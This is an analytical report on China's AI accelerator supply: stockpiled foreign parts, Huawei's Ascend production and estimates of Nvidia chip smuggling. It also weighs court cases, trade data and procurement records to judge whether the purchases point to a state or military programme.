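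Local governments have their own reasons to want working data centres, including investment, tax revenue and the prestige of hosting an AI company. A city might therefore have subsidised Nvidia chips that national regulators preferred it to avoid. Even thousands of H800s in a provincial data centre would not point to a national programme unless the central government had asked for them or had a claim on them.

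## What do China's own chips and stockpiled parts show?

In 2025, Beijing was discouraging purchases of finished Nvidia accelerators while trying to get more foreign parts for Chinese ones. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese officials used trade talks that year to ask Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that accelerators need. Chinese companies had already stockpiled millions of units of this memory, along with processors from Taiwan and chipmaking machines.

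These parts were enough to produce more computing power than all the Nvidia accelerators China had legally bought by April 2025. They are also more closely tied to state policy than the internet companies' purchases, because state money finances much of the Chinese chip industry. But Huawei seems to have built most of its stockpiled memory into chips by the end of 2025, so the stock looks more like a manufacturer's supplies than a wartime reserve.

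### The parts of an accelerator

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or a finished package that contains several. Epoch AI explains that in an accelerator, one or more logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of HBM, each a pile of memory dies, sit beside them. The logic and memory rest on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon, whose dense copper wiring carries data between them. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, for 128 gigabytes in total.

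Different companies make these parts, and US controls cut them off at different times. A manufacturer that expects to lose one part can stockpile it and get the others later. But a surplus of one part is useless without the rest. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, an older model with one die. But they expected Huawei to ship only about 805,000 accelerators, because it would run short of memory.

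Stockpiling chipmaking machines gives longer protection than stockpiling memory, since a memory stack goes into one accelerator but a machine can keep producing for years. However, the machines need servicing, usually by their foreign makers.

### Huawei before its 2020 cutoff

Huawei had stockpiled chips well before the AI controls. In April 2018 the United States imposed export restrictions on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company. Huawei reportedly built up three months' to a year's worth of chips in the second half of that year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Sources quoted in CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020) said the stockpiling began at the end of 2018, soon after Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou. They said the company eventually held enough Intel processors and Xilinx programmable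 chips to last one and a half to two years.

Huawei's reported stock of chips and other components grew by 73.4 percent in 2019, to 167.4 billion yuan ($23.5 billion), while its revenue grew by 19.1 percent, according to Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020). If the stock had grown only as fast as revenue, it would have been about 52 billion yuan ($7 billion) smaller.

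On 15 May 2020 the US government announced that foreign factories using American equipment would need a licence to make Huawei's custom chips. The factories had 120 days to deliver existing orders. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made nearly all of these chips, had begun producing more of Huawei's base-station chips in late 2019. It shipped over two million before the September cutoff, according to a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral.

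A source told Nikkei that Huawei "is preparing stocks for wartime", according to Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?*. The source was describing a company's preparations for sanctions, though out of context the remark could be mistaken for evidence of military planning. Huawei didn't hide the stockpile. Its chairman discussed it with analysts, and the company later said it had spent heavily on chips because of US restrictions, as Zhou and Ma (2021) report in *Profitable Huawei to better serve clients*.

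The stockpile also served the state, because Huawei's base stations went to China's three state-owned mobile carriers, which were building a 5G network that Beijing considered vital to the economy. But the carriers were Huawei's largest customers, so it had a commercial reason to stockpile even without a government order.

The chips did not last long. In March 2021 an analyst told Fortune (2021) that Huawei would run out of them that quarter or the next. The sanctions had already crippled its smartphone business.

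### Dies from Taiwan

The 2020 rule should also have ended TSMC's production of Huawei's accelerators. But Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. Government officials put the number at more than 2 million, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that the higher figure is enough for about 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

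Huawei used shell companies to order the dies from TSMC. Some were officially made for Sophgo, another Chinese firm, but they matched those in Huawei's 910B, as Blablová and Rahman (2025) explain in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules.

Unlike the H20 orders of early 2025, these purchases broke export controls that were already in force. They show how badly Huawei wanted advanced dies, but a company with purely commercial customers would have had the same reason to evade the ban. They also show that Huawei was willing to depend on a Taiwanese factory when it could. If its main aim had been to survive a war over Taiwan, it would have had to treat those dies as a one-off stock while also developing a Chinese supplier. Huawei did work with SMIC, but it needed a Chinese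 supplier to survive the sanctions anyway.

### Memory from South Korea

The memory stockpile is the clearest case of buying ahead of a control. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported for Reuters in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* that by August 2024, Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea's Samsung because they expected US restrictions. One anonymous source said China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. The buyers included Tencent and satellite manufacturers, but the sources did not say what the satellite manufacturers wanted the memory for.

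BIS announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them between those two dates. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had a commercial reason to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers.

Comparing the memory with the H20 shows how much the notice period matters. Washington gave no grace period for the H20, and Chinese buyers received only about 30 percent of what they had reportedly ordered. For the memory, four weeks' notice allowed more than half of the direct Samsung shipments to go through.

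Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, or more than 1.2 million H100e. Industry sources told CSIS that about a quarter of 910Cs fail during assembly, which would reduce the total to a little over 900,000 H100e. That is still about twice the computing power of the Nvidia accelerators that Chinese companies had legally bought by April 2025.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Huawei used the memory quickly. Epoch assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. Production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including losses in assembly. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the remaining 2.8 million stacks in 2026, which would make about 280,000 more 910Cs. These numbers come from a model because Huawei doesn't publish its memory inventory.

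### Chipmaking machines

In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published sales data from the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment, which together have at least 80 percent of the world market. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the 2024 sales.

The committee's leaders had earlier written to the manufacturers that China "is stockpiling semiconductor manufacturing equipment to bolster its national self-sufficiency". Some companies probably bought ahead of controls, but the $38 billion includes maintenance and machines for factories that were already expanding. Because it measures sales, it also includes any machines that went straight into production.

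The controls gave Chinese companies chances to buy equipment early. The United States often exempts Japanese and Dutch suppliers from its equipment rules, and the Japanese and Dutch governments may take six months to impose matching rules, if they do at all. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese companies use the delay to rush-order years' worth of equipment. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, after buying almost none in 2022.

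The memory maker CXMT is a rare case of a company threatened with a restriction that never came. According to Patel and colleagues, it expected the US government to put it on a trade blacklist and stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024. It was still not on the list in September 2025, and was probably still adding machines for HBM. A company that had only moved its planned purchases forward would have cut back by then, so CXMT seems to have wanted to expand as well as protect itself. But Patel and colleagues give no quantities, and CXMT may still have feared a later listing.

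### How many accelerators China has made

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made or sold accelerators totalling about 904,000 H100e by early 2026, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. That is roughly twice the legal purchases from Nvidia.

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 71,000 |
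| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 37,000 |
| Total (H100e rounded separately) | 2,445,000 | 904,000 |

Huawei made about half of the chips, but they supplied more than three quarters of the computing power. Its share depends heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. Much of what analysts count as Chinese production therefore consists of the stockpiled parts, so adding the stockpile to Chinese production would count the same computing power twice.

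Other estimates of production differ widely. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, while Blablová and Rahman cite a reported figure of 200,000 910Bs for the same year. These figures also don't measure how well the chips work. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after failing to complete a training run on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

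### Production in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That would be nearly twice as many chips as it made in 2025, but less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia produces.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei got around part of the problem by designing the Ascend 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM. The chip went into mass production in early 2026 with slower memory, which CXMT could supply in large numbers. It is meant for the first stage of inference, when a model reads a prompt, because that stage depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

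Epoch's estimate for 2026 divides as follows:

| Chip | Units | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory other than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, including stacks left over because Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

It is uncertain how much of the HBM was made in China. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, and Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it sells under its own brand. Either the 240,000 figure is too high or more of the memory came from abroad than Epoch assumes.

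The shortage is also affecting Huawei's customers. Chinese manufacturers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that in September Huawei split its next model, the Ascend 960, into two versions and brought the training version forward by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. In early December it asked potential buyers of one version, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM, according to Peddie's *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026).

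Huawei probably doesn't have a large reserve of suitable memory, since it asks customers to find their own. It could be holding some back for the state, but the older Samsung stacks don't fit even the 950DT. Stockpiled memory becomes less useful as chip designs change, so it makes a poor long-term reserve.

### State money and policy before and after 2022

China was spending heavily on its chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. The House committee puts the first two rounds of the national chip fund, in 2014 and 2019, at a combined $52 billion, and other direct state funding from 2014 to 2021 at about $73 billion. The third round, which began in May 2024, added at least $48 billion. If it lasts about five years, as the earlier rounds did, the fund will spend at nearly twice its previous rate. The committee gives no comparable figure for other state funding after 2021, so it is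 hard to say how much total support has grown.

China's policy of replacing foreign technology also predates the controls. A 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese-made lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, by 2025 and for the most advanced kind by 2030. Allen (2025), a CSIS researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that by 2020 the Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove foreign technology within three years.

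Allen considers the ZTE case of 2018 a turning point for Chinese leaders. Companies also reacted. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began replacing American equipment, and more than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on the project full time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was protecting itself against future ones.

China kept pursuing chip self-reliance after the 2022 controls, with Huawei in a leading role. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. The third round of China's chip fund invested $2 billion in CXMT, the company Huawei needs for memory.

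### Preparation for conflict, or a market that Washington created?

The House committee argues that the build-up is a military danger because an independent Chinese chip industry would help the armed forces carry out their plans and make American threats to cut off chips less effective. Those threats would be less effective whatever Beijing's motive was, as with the oil reserves. The 2015 targets show that China wanted independence before the broad controls, but they don't show that it wanted it for a war. After Washington cut off ZTE and Huawei, China had an obvious peacetime reason to want its own suppliers.

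The opposing view is that Washington created the market for Chinese accelerators by banning better ones. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman. By May 2025 its share had fallen to 50 percent, according to its chief executive. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. Xu was relying on Huawei's own data, but the claim is plausible now that Nvidia sells so little there legally.

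US controls are only partly responsible for this market. Beijing has also kept Nvidia chips out, and its order to government agencies would have created demand for Huawei's accelerators even without US controls. The first controls hurt Huawei's accelerator business. Huawei launched an advanced accelerator in 2019, a year before Nvidia's A100, but the 2020 rule cut off its production at TSMC, and Nvidia benefited. The later bans on Nvidia's chips gave Chinese internet companies a reason to buy Chinese accelerators they would probably have avoided otherwise.

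Allen judges that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies want self-reliance more, but did not necessarily speed up their progress towards it. China came to dominate solar panels, where the United States imposed no export controls. Allen thinks the controls changed which chipmaking machines China bought, but probably not how much it spent on them overall. If so, even the record purchases of 2024 are weak evidence that China was preparing for a confrontation.

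Some of the production did need state support. SMIC reportedly got usable chips from less than half of its advanced dies, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC, and Blablová and Rahman write that yields this low require such support. An ordinary investor might have closed the production line, but the government paid for it, which shows that it valued a domestic supply of chips more than an immediate commercial return. This is better evidence of state direction than the internet companies' purchases, but it points to China's openly declared policy of self-reliance.

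Companies' use of the stockpiled parts counts against the idea that China is preparing for a war in the near future. A government that expected a blockade soon would want to save foreign memory it could not replace, but Huawei has been using up its supply. SMIC and CXMT still depend on foreign chemicals and materials that have only one supplier, according to SemiAnalysis. A war could stop their production even if their factories had years' worth of machines.

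This is much weaker evidence about a long-term plan, because accelerators already installed would keep working after a blockade began, and Chinese factories may need fewer foreign supplies by 2030. The production figures also can't rule out a small military programme. If the army took 5,000 Ascend chips in 2026, that would be about 0.3 percent of Huawei's estimated output, far too few to notice in the totals.

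## What does chip smuggling add to the evidence?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought more Nvidia computing power into China than the company's legal sales of data-centre accelerators had by April of that year. The smuggled chips matter a great deal for what China can do with AI, but they are weaker evidence of what anyone in China intends, because all buyers of banned chips have to get round US law, whatever their purpose, and the known cases identify few of the final customers.

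Companies stockpile a chip while it is still legal to buy, and turn to smugglers once it is banned or if Nvidia was never allowed to sell it in China. Because smuggled chips are so expensive, most buyers probably want them for immediate use. Heavy smuggling suggests that many Chinese buyers had not stockpiled enough to cover their needs.

### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Researchers have to estimate chip smuggling from the parts that become known. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) looks at both the chips leaving legitimate suppliers outside China and the sales by dealers inside China. Almost every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two counts should roughly agree.

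The first count starts with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that someone had diverted chips to China or that chips had gone missing. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases, concerning the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of that computing power.

Epoch then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes the reporting is about 80 percent accurate overall. It also counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips reportedly missing from Megaspeed's data centres.

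Epoch then accounts for undiscovered smuggling by dividing the reduced total by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Its middle value for that rate is 25 percent, which implies that three chips went unnoticed for every chip in a known case.

A rough calculation shows how much the total depends on this rate. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others gives 191,000 H100e, and 80 percent of that is 153,000.

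| Assumed detection rate | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch runs its calculation many times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain number. Its median for this count is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce nearly all of that range.

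The evidence for the detection rate is thin. Epoch drew partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. It argues that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments, so a larger share of chip smuggling than of the drug trade should eventually come to light. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how often chip smugglers get caught. Epoch also gives the top of its range as 80 percent in one place and 60 percent in another.

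The second count multiplies the number of dealers in China by their sales. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell them. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The low figures give fewer than 8,000 chips, the high figures give 1.8 million, and middle values of about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give 120,000.

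Epoch then raises this estimate because it thinks only about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find. The median estimate from this count is 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch averages the two counts, giving more weight to the first, to reach its final estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging itself narrows the range, so the higher lower bound is not entirely due to better evidence. Five of the twelve cases, all small, also appear in both counts.

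If the median estimate is right, smuggling supplied 50% more computing power than the 441,000 H100e that Chinese companies had legally bought from Nvidia by April 2025, and about a third of China's total. At the top of the range, smuggling supplied more than legal imports and Chinese factories combined.

### Other estimates

The two main alternatives to Epoch's estimate come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which covered 2024, and ChinaTalk, which extended CNAS's work to 2025. Both estimates are lower than Epoch's, but the ranges overlap heavily. The table gives them in H100 equivalents (H100e), the unit Epoch uses to compare them.

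| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer on the number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000 over the two years. Epoch assumes that smugglers carried more powerful models, and thinks that about half of the chips in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

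The three estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took much of the method for its dealer count from CNAS. If CNAS badly misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error would affect all three estimates, but not Epoch's count of diversion cases.

### Trade records and seizures

Customs data provide a check that doesn't rely on court cases or dealers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, or about 30 percent of Epoch's median estimate.

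The gap may have an innocent explanation. Two countries' trade statistics rarely match, and an exporter may give Hong Kong as the destination of goods that later cross into the mainland. Some of the servers may also have contained no banned chips. But a sixfold difference is large, and the result fits the other estimates. This result can't be added to those estimates, because the court cases may involve some of the same servers.

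Individual shipping records show far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or an average of $268,000 per shipment, roughly the price of one high-end server. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

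Seizures have been small too. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another interception in October. The two shipments total less than 1 percent of the gap in the trade data. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips only since 2025, so its customs officers have had little time to build a record of seizures.

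### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 from a manufacturer widely believed to be Supermicro.

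The indictment alleges that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, but it gives a value only for those that went between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million. Press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. If only the $510 million worth had reached China, the case would involve about 29,000 H100e instead of 141,000. The rough calculation above, with a 25 percent detection rate, would then give a total of about 370,000 H100e instead of 612,000.

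One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

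Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine more people in August, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). They accuse the nine of helping forge documents to hide the export of AI servers to China.

Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or who used them. The US attorney in New York said the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues", but that is the sellers' commercial motive. The Justice Department's announcement refers to the buyers only as customers in China.

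### The Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker, and no court has tested it. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch quotes, the Singapore-based company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's list includes the difference of 50,000 chips.

In a letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Cotton's office (2025) cited a report that US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The senator saw this as a sign of diversion, but some of the chips may have been waiting for installation, and when they were found, they had not been smuggled into China.

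Megaspeed remains under criminal investigation. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that the inquiry had begun in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. A week after the statement, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state in the rule that any diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

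Singapore is also still investigating Megaspeed. Police released the company's former chief executive, Alice Huang, because they found no basis for prosecution, the prime minister said, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys US export law. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the census accounts for all 50,000 chips, Epoch's list of alleged diversions will shrink by about two fifths.

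### Smaller cases

The joint statement counts 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration. New cases have continued to appear since Epoch published its estimate in April 2026. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues' *5G CATS* (2026) reports that the owner of a Californian server business was arrested on 1 October on an indictment alleging the diversion of servers worth more than $300 million. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 servers in November.

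Such cases support Epoch's assumption that its list was incomplete, but they can't show whether the list covered a tenth of the trade or half. Courts have also confirmed very little of the volume, though one plea deal supports Epoch's figure of 1,776 H100s in one of the smaller cases.

### Why the buyers hide

Any Chinese buyer of a banned chip has to deceive American officials, so the deception is almost no evidence of what kind of customer is behind a shipment. One broker on Epoch's list arranged a $120 million order for about 2,400 chips on behalf of a Chinese electrical appliance company.

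Chip traders deceive suppliers and US officials outside China but operate more openly inside it, where reselling controlled chips isn't illegal. Dealers there have advertised the chips on online marketplaces and talked to American reporters, and a cottage industry services the banned chips, according to Cotton's letter. This openness fits traders trying to get round US law better than it fits a secret government programme, which would more likely hide its purchases inside China as well.

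But reporters can only find the dealers who are open about their business. Epoch assumes that between 4 and 43 percent of smuggled chips bypass such dealers, with a middle value of 18 percent. Applying that middle value to Epoch's median estimate of the total gives nearly 120,000 H100e, easily enough for a military project that needs a few thousand chips. Because this figure rests on an assumption about what reporters missed, it is consistent with hidden state buyers but isn't evidence that they exist.

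### What the rise during the H20 ban suggests

Smuggling seems to have increased when Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in the following three months. Epoch estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents. Demand appeared to weaken again after Washington relaxed the restriction in July.

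This pattern suggests that many buyers were ordinary companies replacing a legal supply they had lost. A small military project would have had little reason to buy more chips just then. A state building a large reserve might have had one, but only if it had been relying on H20s.

The timing has other possible explanations, though. Nvidia's B200, the most popular smuggled chip that spring, was new, so some customers may have wanted it whether or not they could still buy H20s. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case moved so soon after the restriction that the customers had probably ordered many of them before it.

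Epoch's model can't show whether smuggling replaced legal chips during the ban, because it assumes part of the increase in smuggling. It raises the limit on dealers' sales in that period because of the Financial Times report. The second half of 2025 would be a better test, because Beijing was then discouraging H20 purchases and the legal trade did not recover. If smuggling was replacing legal chips, it should have risen again, but Epoch does not know whether it did.

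### Beijing's tolerance

The Chinese government could do much more to stop this trade. It closely controls its ports and its internet, yet dealers have sold the chips openly for years. If the gap in the Malaysian data consists of smuggled servers, Chinese customs recorded their arrival and let them in.

Beijing has ordinary reasons to tolerate the smuggling. Few governments enforce another country's export controls, especially controls aimed at themselves, and the chips help Chinese companies that are short of computing power. A government planning a secret programme would also let the chips in, so Beijing's tolerance is about as likely whether or not it has such a plan. The tolerance does suggest that, at least until 2025, Beijing was content to have the chips in the country, where it could later use them.

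Beijing's tolerance of smuggling may have limits. In 2026, small quantities of H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries while Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. If those buyers were avoiding Chinese officials as well as American ones, they were unlikely to be buying on Beijing's behalf.

### Signs of official involvement

Proof that officials had ordered, paid for or protected the shipments would be much stronger evidence of a state programme. Public evidence that officials directed the smuggling is slight and mostly concerns Megaspeed, though the House Select Committee on China describes smuggling as part of a Chinese campaign.

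Alice Huang was in contact with China's main spy agency for more than a year, according to New York Times reporting cited in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The US government suspected her of spying. She was also close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so the agency might have wanted information about Nvidia rather than the chips themselves. Even if the reporting is right, it does not show that the agency directed Megaspeed's purchases.

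Megaspeed's ownership is disputed too. Cotton called it a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. *US blacklists Megaspeed* describes 7Road as a gaming enterprise and does not mention state ownership. C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Even if Megaspeed did smuggle chips and had a state-owned parent, it could have been smuggling for profit.

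The November blacklist also points towards a commercial customer. One of the seven companies BIS listed is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and has an obvious use for banned chips, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS again alleges only a risk of diversion, so the listing doesn't show that Alibaba received any banned chips.

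The lack of identified government buyers is weak evidence that there were none, because prosecutors need to prove that the chips left for China illegally, which they can do without finding out who eventually used them.

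## Do the military and the state end up with the chips?

Smuggling cases rarely identify the final users, so researchers turn to Chinese records instead. These show that military units have openly sought banned Nvidia chips for years, and the units have probably received some. The documented quantities are tiny compared with China's total stock, and the records don't connect them to the large orders of 2023 and 2025. But public records don't include secret purchases and contain little about rented computing power. The army can also use AI models that private companies trained on their own chips, so it can benefit without having any itself.

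### How researchers trace the users

Chinese public bodies, including many army units, publish tenders and award notices when they buy equipment. A tender invites suppliers to bid and often names the chip the buyer wants, though some tenders allow any chip that matches an Nvidia chip's specifications. An award notice names the winning supplier and usually the price, but neither document proves that the supplier delivered anything.

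The People's Liberation Army (PLA) can also keep a purchase secret. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They warn that their collection leaves out classified documents and may not represent the PLA's buying as a whole.

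Company records can reveal who is behind a supplier. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that Rithmax, a young server company, had given the authorities phone numbers also used by subsidiaries of Inspur, a server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023. At least 22 inventors on Rithmax's patent applications share names with inventors at an Inspur subsidiary. These overlaps suggest that the companies are connected, but they don't show that any particular chip passed from one to the other.

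The same investigation compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partner firms with award notices. At least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted institutions with military ties. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and the chipmaker said that joining its partner network does not mean a firm receives products from Nvidia.

Published papers and code, unlike purchase records, give evidence of chips in use. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated this with Tencent's code for training a large model. The code relied on a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia chips have supported only since the A100 generation, and a way of linking chips that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These clues narrowed the possibilities to a few modern data-centre chips, but the code alone was not enough to tell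 an A100 from an H100. (Tencent had said publicly that it used H20s.) The method works only on organisations that publish their code, which a weapons laboratory is unlikely to do.

### What universities and research institutes bought

In September 2026 C4ADS reported that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

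These ties vary widely in strength. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists four A100s that a state-owned institute under the industry ministry wanted for a communications management platform. It also lists Shanghai Maritime University, which sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university is linked to defence because it has supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder, and its tender had not yet been awarded. A buyer could misstate its purpose, but most Chinese universities are public, so a tie to the government is little evidence of how a university uses its chips.

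Fifty-six chips is about one for every 8,300 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. This ratio doesn't measure the share of smuggled chips that universities or the military received. C4ADS counted a chip only if a university or institute bought it within a six-and-a-half-month period, published the contract and named the model, while Epoch's estimate covers all buyers over two years. Some of the 56 may not have been smuggled, since an A100 could have entered China legally before October 2022 and been resold later.

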